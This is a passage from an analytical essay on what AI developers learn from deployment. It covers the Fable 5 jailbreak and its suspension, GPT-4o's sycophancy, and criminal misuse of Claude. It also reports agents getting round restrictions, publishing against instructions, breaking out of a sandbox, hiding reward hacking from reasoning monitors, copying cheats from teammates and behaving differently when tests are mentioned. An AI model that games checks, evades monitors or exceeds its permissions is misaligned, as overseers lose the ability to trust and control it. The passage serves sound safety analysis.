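OpenAI concludes that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", because no fixed set of tests can cover everything a model will do. This is partly right, since OpenAI did learn from use and wrote better tests as a result. But the users were a small, monitored group inside the company, and even a critic of early public release, such as Mizrahi, could accept most of what OpenAI did. The case is good evidence for starting with internal deployment and being ready to stop. It provides little evidence on whether millions of customers should have a model before its developer understands it.

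Better testing might also have found both of the failures that OpenAI describes in detail. The first happened during an internal evaluation, in which the model was trying to train a small language model in as few steps as possible and took about an hour to get round a restriction. The second happened while it was working on a problem with an automated grading system. Tests with longer tasks would have had a good chance of producing similar behaviour, so OpenAI mainly learned from internal use which tests it should have been running.

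The replay is weak evidence that the repair worked. OpenAI does not say how many tasks it used, and a good result on a small set cannot rule out fairly frequent misses. Staff had also studied these failures before designing the safeguards, so new kinds of misbehaviour may be harder to catch. The model did not always repeat its original behaviour in the replay, partly because staff could not reconstruct the conditions exactly.

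OpenAI's judgement of severity is also debatable. One action the safeguards missed was a command to shut down every process on the machine that the model had permission to stop. It did no damage because it timed out, but someone who rated near misses by what could have happened might not have called it low severity.

The weeks of use after the repair are better evidence because they included new tasks. But the count of violations may leave out any that the monitoring system missed.

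OpenAI could pause the model but could not take back what it had published. Staff quickly closed the public post, but other people working on the same problem had already seen and used the method. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 submitted while another company was evaluating that model. This leak was harmless because it gave people a better way to train a small model. If OpenAI's model had published private data instead, pausing it would not have helped the people the data belonged to. Limiting the number of users reduces how many people can instruct a model, but not what the model can reach.

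### The suspension and return of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which the company considered better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers that block requests for help with hacking. Anthropic set these classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

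According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own teams, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic expected people to find narrower jailbreaks and began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate them.

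Within three days, researchers at Amazon found a narrower one. They prompted Fable 5 in a way that made it identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Ten days earlier, an executive order had set up voluntary cooperation on releases. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the Commerce Department's order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

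Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that anything the model reveals when an attempt gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. Repeated attempts would also give the company more chances to notice. The 99 per cent figure applies only to this technique, so it does not show how well the classifier would work against a new one.

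The repair also made the product worse for some customers. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but does not say by how much. Even a small increase could affect many people, because harmless requests are much more common than attacks. Suppose one coding request in 100,000 is an attack, and the new classifier wrongly blocks one extra harmless request in every 1,000. It would then block about 100 extra harmless requests for each attack. A blocked request goes to the weaker Opus 4.8, so the customer usually gets a worse answer rather than none.

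Further use can help developers reduce how often safeguards flag harmless requests. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* mentions a later update to Fable 5's biology safeguards that substantially reduced these false alarms. The company had also promised to refine the hacking classifier.

### Was the bypass dangerous?

Anthropic thinks the bypass gave attackers nothing new. When the company tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. On this view, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards blocked only as a precaution.

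Some outsiders agreed. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told ClearanceJobs (2026) that the technique amounted to asking for a code review, which developers do every day. The R Street Institute, a think tank, objected that the government had not restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.5, even though the same technique worked on it.

The government considered the problem much more serious. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, unnamed officials say that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5 through Fable 5, and accuse Anthropic of not taking the problem seriously enough. A source close to the company told FOX Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything, and that in their first call officials gave no details and only asked it to withdraw Fable 5 within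 90 minutes.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, finds a factual basis for the government's concern that foreign military intelligence services might use the models, given what the models could reportedly do. But it calls a licence requirement for every foreign person in the world unprecedented, and notes that the Commerce Department had previously advised companies that remote access to software was not an export. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

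Anthropic has the more specific evidence, and comparing Fable 5 with weaker models is the right way to test whether the bypass gave attackers anything new. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself, had a strong interest in the result, and covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. If the same prompts worked on other software, Fable 5 might find serious flaws there that weaker models would miss. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic blocked this technique, which suggests that officials came to see the problem as at least fixable.

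If Anthropic is right, releasing Fable 5 exposed a minor gap, and the repair inconvenienced customers for little gain in safety. More valuably, the release showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. The Patriot's engineers had also failed to judge severity. Anthropic has since started drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

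If the government is right, anyone could have used a dangerous hacking tool for three days, and it was lucky that Amazon's researchers found the problem and officials heard about it. In that case, releasing the model was a reckless way to discover the fault, even though the repair worked.

On either reading, the people known to have found the bypass were specialists at large companies. Anthropic could have given them private access to Fable 5 for a few weeks before the public launch. They might still have missed the bypass, since other specialists had already spent thousands of hours on the safeguards. But the episode supports a longer limited preview more than it supports general release.

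### Catching criminals through their use of Claude

Monitoring can also reveal how criminals use a model. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal demanded ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000 and used Claude at nearly every stage, from breaking into networks to working out how much each victim could pay.

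Anthropic banned the accounts, shared technical details with other organisations and began developing a classifier for this kind of activity. It does not say exactly when it detected the criminal, but its count of victims covers about a month, so the criminal probably worked for several weeks before the company intervened. The intervention came too late for those 17 organisations, though it may have protected others. Anthropic also added a detection method so that its standard enforcement system would catch similar behaviour, which suggests the system had not been catching it reliably.

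AI-assisted extortion continued after the ban and the new classifier. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Several involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. In one case, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. They also used an AI access key stolen from one victim to attack others for about three weeks. Monitoring that takes weeks to identify an attacker does little to stop a theft that takes hours, although it can still prevent the next one.

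Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos in this period. This is encouraging but not very strong evidence that the models' safeguards work. Fable 5 was available for only about two of the nine months, access to Mythos was restricted, and the company can count only the misuse it detects. Anthropic also says its published cases are the most notable rather than typical, so they cannot show what share of criminals it catches.

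Some of these cases support OpenAI's conclusion that monitoring should look at more than one action at a time. In April 2026, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on a network of over 20 dating apps. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Viewed alone, each conversation looked like ordinary role-play rather than deception. In another case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the work into smaller tasks across several sessions.

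Sometimes the first warning comes from another company. OpenAI reports in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) that a lead from WhatsApp prompted it to investigate a Cambodian network that used ChatGPT for romance and investment scams. The network may have contacted hundreds of people. OpenAI could see the scammers writing their messages, but a messaging service is probably better placed to notice when someone sends them to many strangers.

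### Why the companies were able to respond

Only OpenAI's long-running model was limited to a small group of users from the start. This reduced the number of people it could harm, and failures were easier to investigate because users and developers worked for the same company. But a small group of users, like a small set of tests, can easily miss rare faults.

The companies also needed records to investigate misuse. Anthropic's decision to keep Fable 5 data for 30 days helped it investigate jailbreaks, but Anthropic says the policy carried "real costs" with customers. It still had reason to keep the data, because better privacy for honest customers can make some misuse harder to detect. The 2026 misuse report describes a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude and hid its traffic by using a service that did not retain data. Some of those researchers worked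 on making viruses more dangerous.

Central control was essential in all these cases. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off and restore it with a new classifier because the model ran on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. OpenAI could roll back a faulty GPT-4o update in 2025 for the same reason.

Banning an account is a weaker remedy than withdrawing a model. The operator of the platform for researchers returned within days of Anthropic's ban and later used accounts registered to new identities. Withdrawing the model would have stopped that operator, but it would also have cut off every legitimate customer.

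A company must also be willing to use its power to stop. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May an OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet from their sandbox, and that the evaluation continued after an alert in June. In July the agents broke into Hugging Face and ran their own code on 41 servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

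## When has learning from AI use entrenched a fault or spread it?

Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had clear warnings that something was wrong. The problem with its April 2025 update to ChatGPT was harder to see, since most of the company's measurements suggested that the update was an improvement, partly because users liked the fault.

### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes AI sycophancy as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues people's approval, often through flattery or agreement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, became sycophantic. In one stage of training, the model answers prompts, several reward signals score the answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and appeal to users, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring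 answers more likely.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, which gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, but none of the tests used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users in the A/B test had reacted well, and later called this decision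 "the wrong call".

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

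The feedback loop worked quickly once the update was out. OpenAI's mistake came earlier, when it gave more weight to the trial than to its testers. The trial measured whether users liked the answers, which was a poor check because OpenAI had just trained the model to write answers that users liked. Newport's depth recorder was a poor check on the Mark 14 torpedo for the same reason, since it had the same error as the torpedo's depth control. A larger trial would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

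### Why more feedback can strengthen a fault

Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 60 per cent of flattering answers and 55 per cent of frank ones. With 100 ratings of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a developer could easily miss the gap. With a million ratings of each, the standard error is about 0.07 points and the gap is clear. Because the extra ratings reduce the noise without correcting users' bias towards flattery, training on them more reliably makes the model flattering.

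Other reward signals can prevent this, but a small change in their weighting may be enough to undo their effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.05 higher than a frank one on user approval and 0.02 lower on everything else. If approval makes up a share *w* of the total score, the flattering answer wins when 0.05*w* > 0.02(1 − *w*), or when *w* is above about 29 per cent. Raising the share from 25 to 30 per cent would then switch the model from frank answers to flattering ones, although users' tastes had not changed. Something like this may have happened to GPT-4o, but OpenAI does not give the actual figures.

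Developers may eventually be able to measure this pressure before it causes trouble. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a mathematical framework for working out which training pressures make a trait more common.

Thumbs-up ratings are a poor target, like the body count in Vietnam, and they measure one answer at a time. Someone may enjoy each of 50 flattering answers and still make a bad decision because of them. OpenAI said in its first account that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with faults that users come to regret, but not with those they keep enjoying.

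### Why GPT-4o came back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, but brought it back for paying subscribers because users objected so strongly. Some had grown attached to GPT-4o, which had a reputation for pleasing people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

OpenAI (2026) gives a milder account of the protest. It says some subscribers needed more time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. It adds that their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds.

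This was a mild case of lock-in. OpenAI could switch the model off at any time, but by then some of its customers did not want it to. The case is not clear-cut, because OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update, and people can like a warm tone without being misled by it. But a company that uses such feedback to design its next model risks keeping the flattery along with the warmth, and OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether the newer models flattered people less.

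Families of some users have also sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o contributed to suicides. The complaints extend beyond the few days of the April update. If the allegations are true, the rollback removed the most obvious flattery but left a much more serious problem, and restoring the model in August prolonged it.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about six months after first removing it. Business and education customers could use it in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI said it retired the model because it had improved the newer ones and only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates how attached people were, because free users could not choose the model after its first removal.

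### A penalty that hid the evidence

Anyone who read GPT-4o's answers could see the flattery. Other faults show up mainly in a model's written reasoning, and an attempt to fix such a fault can hide it without removing it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an example involving reward hacking, or cheating for a high score. A penalty for such cheating had fallen by accident on a model's written reasoning as well as on its work. To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

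- Words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning.
- Signs of hacking in its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent.
- The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure, there were 126 hacks at the end of training for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who tracked hacking by counting suspicious words would have thought it had fallen by more than half, when it had probably risen by a quarter.

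In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, though one small run is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in other models. Even at the end, a monitor reading the reasoning could still have caught nearly two-thirds of the hacks.

In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Mowshowitz argues that developers should train a model only on its final output and never on the reasoning they monitor for misbehaviour. He cites an OpenAI paper in which models under enough training pressure learned to hide their intentions. The rule is easy to break by mistake. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8 per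 cent of training episodes, and that this was at least its second such accident.

Google's model was still in training, but a developer could make the same mistake after release. If staff find misbehaviour by reading a released model's reasoning, and then train the model until that kind of reasoning disappears, they may lose their best way of finding the next case.

A fall in measured cheating can also be misleading. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered by Cawley (2026) in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. But a researcher writing as peralice (2026) in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* first measured almost no cheating in most tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, then found that the model had misdescribed some of its solutions. In one test designed to tempt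 it, Fable 5.2 cheated 34 per cent of the time, but only 7 per cent when a line in the prompt mentioned a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it is a reason to check the solutions as well as the model's account of them.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents that work in teams can also learn from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 preregistered experiments, with six advanced models and 20,111 agents, to test whether they learn to cheat this way.

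The agents wrote programs that had to pass an automated test, and the test was faulty. They had instructions not to get round it and could report the fault instead, according to Newsroom America's *When AI agents learn to cheat from their colleagues* (2026). They could also see a shared record of their teammates' work, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat there. Three of the comparisons were as follows:

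| Situation | Cheated after exposure to a cheat | Cheated without exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Same problem, after a teammate's cheat was accepted | 94% | 4% |
| New problem, with an empty record | 70% | 32% |
| Network of 256 agents, with or without a cheating neighbour | 44% | 2% |

Some agents also cheated without an example to copy. When Vaid told them that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty.

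Vaid concludes that rejecting a cheat offers little protection once other agents have seen it. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, but 59 of 172 agents (34 per cent) still cheated. This is far below 94 per cent, so rejection may help more than Vaid suggests, though the two figures come from different experiments. In another experiment, which varied only the label on the cheat, most agents copied it even when it was labelled "rejected".

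In the networks, cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent of agents over successive rounds. The number of connections matters because, by a rough calculation, if exposure gives an agent a 44 per cent chance of cheating, the number of new cheaters keeps growing only if each cheater reaches more than about 2.3 agents who have not yet seen the cheat. Newsroom America reports that warnings from honest agents limited the spread, so a network can pass on corrections too.

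Unlike in these experiments, most tests in real workplaces are not broken on purpose, and people may read the code. The choice of model also makes a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, the software developer Mawer (2026) checked Vaid's result by planting an approved cheat in a body of code and running Anthropic's Claude Code on it 200 times. Mawer also found no copying, which by the rule of three puts the copying rate in that setting below about 1.5 per cent. But none of the runs removed the cheat either, so the fault would have stayed in the code. Mawer thinks agents pick up cheating from the rules for accepting work rather than from the code around them, which would explain the difference from Vaid's result.

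Faults also appear to have spread outside Vaid's experiments. Miranda (2026) reports in *Google descubre que su IA hace trampa al intentar resolver problemas matemáticos* that 100 agents working on mathematical problems in a Google DeepMind study learned to cheat among themselves. People and at least one AI agent also built on the method that OpenAI's long-running model had published against instructions.

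Vaid's percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often agents cheat in ordinary use. The experiments are better evidence of how cheating could spread when agents share a record of past work and an automated check decides what to accept. A company with this setup should delete any cheat it finds from the record, because other agents may copy it even if it is marked as rejected.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

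Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot carry out a rollback like GPT-4o's, because anyone can copy the weights and run them offline. Deleting the original download does not affect those copies. The developer can publish a repaired version, but people determined to misuse the model have little reason to install it.

Users who hold the weights can also remove many of the safeguards. A filter that checks a model's output is usually a separate program, which they can leave out. They can also train the model further on their own material, as the Middlebury terrorism researchers did with GPT-2. The developer cannot see any of this, so the feedback loop fails to detect the problem as well as to deliver the repair.

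In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material online, reported that offenders were using openly available image generators to make such material. Offenders could run the generators on their own computers, where the developers could not see what they were making. Learning about the abuse could help developers train later models more carefully, but they could not take back the models offenders already had.

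Publishing a model's weights does protect users from bad updates imposed by the developer. Central control let OpenAI deliver the flattering update to everyone in two days, though it also let the company remove it in about a day. Someone running a private copy keeps the version they chose. Outside researchers can also study the copy and may find faults that the developer missed. These advantages make a much stronger case for publishing a model whose worst failure is flattery than for publishing one that could help somebody make a weapon.

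### Would these faults have gone unnoticed without use?

OpenAI argues that, for subtle problems such as changes in tone, "real-world use helps us spot problems". Its own case only partly supports this. Users' reactions did help OpenAI recognise the flattery within days, but it already knew sycophancy was a risk and could have written a test for it before the launch. It added such tests to its launch process after the rollback.

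OpenAI's stronger example is its discovery of how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. No laboratory test could have measured that, and it makes flattery far more dangerous than it would be in a program used only for writing code.

The argument does not apply to the other discoveries about AI agents and their reasoning, because neither required public use. Google found its hidden shortcuts by analysing a training run, and Vaid found the spread of cheating in controlled experiments. When a model's weights are published, use can reveal harm, but the developer can no longer withdraw the model causing it.

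Even with GPT-4o, OpenAI's choice of which feedback to follow mattered a great deal. ChatGPT's users supplied both the ratings that had encouraged the flattery and the reactions that exposed it. OpenAI has since promised to block a launch when testers raise serious concerns about a model's behaviour, even if the trial results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and comment on them. Volunteers can explain what feels wrong about an answer, which users can't do with a thumbs-up, but they may be less likely than other users to depend on ChatGPT for advice.

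## When is it worth deploying a system in order to learn about it?

A pilot is a small deployment meant to show whether a larger one would be safe. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned to run one by giving volunteers early access to a ChatGPT update. A pilot is worth running if it is likely to reveal a serious fault and unlikely to do much damage itself.

### The value of a pilot

Suppose a new system has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful. Releasing it to everyone is worth +10 if it is safe and −200 if it is harmful, on whatever scale the developer uses to compare benefits with harms. On average, releasing it at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11. Never releasing it is worth 0, which is better.

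Now suppose the developer first gives the system to 1 per cent of users, which brings 1 per cent of the benefits and harms. If the system is harmful, the pilot has a 90 per cent chance of showing this, and the developer withdraws it. Otherwise the developer releases it to everyone. The value of this plan has three parts:

- The pilot itself costs 1 per cent of 11, or 0.11.
- Safe systems go on to full release, which adds 0.9 × 10 = 9.
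- A harmful system gets through with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which costs 0.01 × 200 = 2.

The total is about +6.9. Knowing the answer in advance would be worth only +9, so a very small pilot captures most of the possible gain. But the result changes completely if either condition fails:

| Plan | Average value |
|---|---|
| Never release | 0 |
| Release to everyone at once | −11 |
| Pilot does 1% of the harm and catches 90% of harmful systems | +6.9 |
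| Pilot can do the full harm | −10.9 |
| A harmful system hides its fault during the pilot | −11.1 |

If the pilot can do the full harm, the developer learns that the system is harmful only after the damage is done. If the system hides its fault during the pilot, the pilot goes well whether or not the system is harmful, and the developer releases it. In both situations, running a pilot is much worse than never releasing the system.

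With the other numbers unchanged, the pilot is still worth running if it catches more than about 56 per cent of harmful systems, or if it risks less than about 35 per cent of the full harm. These margins shrink as the possible harm grows. If it were 10,000 instead of 200, the 1 per cent pilot would by itself cause about 10 in harm on average, more than the 9 the developer could gain from it. The developer would need a much smaller pilot that still caught more than 99 per cent of harmful systems.

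A laboratory test that hurt nobody would be as valuable as the original pilot if it caught about 89 per cent of harmful systems. If tests and pilots find the same faults, tests are slightly better. The argument for learning from deployment therefore depends on deployment revealing faults that tests miss.

### Waiting for information or creating it

Economists have studied a version of this problem since the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considers whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be if left alone. Development is permanent, whereas people who wait can still develop the land later and will know more by then. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. The OECD calls the quantity they identified "quasi-option value" and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying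 an irreversible commitment.

If the possible harm in the example is 50 instead of 200, releasing the system now is worth 9 − 5 = +4, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours release. But if nobody can reverse the release, and research will establish within a year whether the system is harmful, waiting is worth 9, less whatever is lost by delaying. The quasi-option value is the difference in value between deciding with the information and deciding without it, which is 5 here even for a decision-maker with no special fear of risk.

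The argument for waiting requires that the information arrive whether or not anyone goes ahead. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) call this assumption "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value*. Economists who write about AI reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about learning.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about a new technology's risks as time passes, at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. In their model, the new technology can replace an old one in every sector of the economy and improves faster. It may also lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses, and some sectors could not then switch back. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that there will not be one.

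Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming and λ the rate at which it would arrive. As long as no disaster occurs, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20 per cent and λ is 0.05 per year, so a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8 per cent, and after 40 to about 3 per cent.

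The best policy in this example is to adopt the new technology very slowly at first and then faster. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, against 2 per cent for the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and when benefits grow quickly, most of them lie far in the future, so a short delay loses little. This holds only if the damage would be large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the new technology's output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt more.

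Their formula implies that no sector should adopt the technology for roughly the first 18 years in the slow case, or the first 9 in the fast case. Companies have not waited that long for AI. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) cites a Census Bureau finding that 35.3 per cent of American firms with at least 250 employees were using AI in some part of their business in late March 2026. The comparison is loose, because some of those firms may only have tried a chatbot, while the formula assumes that a sector can never go back. The example also rests on guesses. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20 per cent starting probability by doubling the median answer in a survey about existential risk.

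In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes instead that people learn about harms only by adopting the technology. In this two-period model, the chance of discovering a system's harms equals the share of the economy that uses it. If adoption is reversible, the best choice is to adopt fully or not at all, and full adoption can be right even when it does more harm than good at first.

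In the pilot example, if everyone uses the system for one period, they lose 11 on average but find out whether it is harmful. Each later period is then worth 9, because they keep the system only if it is safe. It therefore takes two later periods to make up for the loss.

If adoption is irreversible, Gans's advice depends on how optimistic people are at first. Optimists, who would have adopted the technology, should start more slowly to learn before committing fully. Pessimists, who would have rejected it, may have reason to try it on a small scale in case the results justify going further.

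Gans accepts that some learning can happen in a laboratory, as it does with drugs and building materials, but thinks this works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. In schools, for example, AI may at first make students' work harder to assess and discourage students, but later give them better ways to learn. A short experiment might detect only the early effects.

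### How much a small trial can teach

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a trial on a limited number of users, after which a regulator approves the system for full release or has it withdrawn. Developers in the model are more optimistic about harms than the rest of society, so without regulation they would release too widely. If the expected harm is low enough, the best policy is to skip the trial. The paper cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of a company limiting access in order to learn.

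Guerreiro and colleagues find that a trial has no role when a release is irreversible. In their model, the regulator should then allow systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbid the rest. This follows from the model's simplifying assumption that the second period has no weight if a release is irreversible. In reality, a trial on 1 per cent of users could still inform a decision about the other 99 per cent, even if the first group could never go back.

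The paper's formula for learning is its most useful part for comparing these theories. The chance that a trial produces information is (*m*/*κ*)^*α*, where *m* is the number of users in the trial, *κ* is the number needed to be sure of an answer, and *α* is less than 1. When *α* is small, most of that chance comes from the first few users. If certainty requires the whole population, a trial on 1 per cent of it has a 10 per cent chance of producing information when *α* is 0.5. The chance rises to 90 per cent, as in the pilot example, when *α* is about 0.02. Gans's assumption amounts to setting *α* at 1, which gives the same trial a 1 per cent chance.

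None of these papers estimates *α* from data, and it probably varies a great deal between faults. A trial on a small share of a large population is enough to find faults that occur at random. If 1 per cent of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users each took one turn, they would have a 95 per cent chance of encountering a fault that occurs once in about 2.3 million turns. But a 1 per cent trial may show almost nothing about faults that arise from scale itself, such as effects on elections or on how a whole generation learns to write, and for these Gans's assumption is closer to the truth.

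Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that everyone knows whether the trial produced information. When a real pilot reveals no problems, the system may be safe, or people may have missed a fault. OpenAI's trial of its flattering update seemed informative but led to the wrong conclusion.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning from both time and scale, which is more realistic because some side effects appear only after a technology has been in use for long enough. The Patriot's clock error, for instance, appeared only with longer running, so using more batteries for an hour each would not have revealed it. In their model, nobody can reduce the scale of a technology once it has grown, so scaling up slowly keeps open the option of stopping later. They find that the policy with the best worst-case result is a limit on how much a company may scale up in each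 period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in.

A company deciding whether to use AI in its own business faces a smaller version of the same choice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) favours a pilot when the company will gain abilities that stay useful after the next model replaces the current one, but it derives no general rule for going faster or waiting longer.

### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

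The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a broader argument for learning from use in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He objected to "trial without error", his name for a rule that nobody may try anything new until they have shown that it will do no harm. People find out what is harmful largely by trying things, so the rule prevents them from getting the evidence it requires. It can also lead to deaths, because people remain exposed to old dangers that the new technology might have reduced.

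In the pilot example, a developer who had to prove the system safe before any use would never release it and would give up 6.9. This loss is easy to overlook because the people an unreleased product would have helped usually can't be identified. The troops who waited 21 months for the first MRAP contract were an exception.

Wildavsky's argument depends on errors staying small. He wanted many people to try different things in limited ways, so that they would encounter dangers small enough to survive and become better at handling unexpected ones, an ability he called resilience. He thought prevention made sense mainly where people could predict dangers well.

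Wildavsky's argument supports running many small trials much better than it supports releasing a single system to everybody. The MRAP programme met his condition, since several companies built competing designs and few of the vehicles went to waste. OpenAI's update that made ChatGPT flatter users met it less well, because all users received the same change almost at once.

It also does not explain how anyone can know beforehand that an error will be small. Croy raised the same difficulty about Collingridge's advice. Before running a trial, somebody has to estimate the worst it could do, and that estimate cannot come from the trial itself.

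### If the first serious failure is the last

Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned for about two decades that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. He thinks people can't deal with this danger by ordinary trial and error, because a mistake would leave no one to try again. His essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) is about the "first critical try", the first time people run an AI that is capable of killing them all.

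Yudkowsky thinks human science could solve the problem given 100 years and as many attempts as it needed. In the early decades of the field, most neural networks used the sigmoid, a mathematical function that transmits training signals badly through many layers. A much simpler function works far better, but researchers took decades to discover it and establish that it did. Yudkowsky argues that people will be relying on the equivalent of sigmoids on the first critical try.

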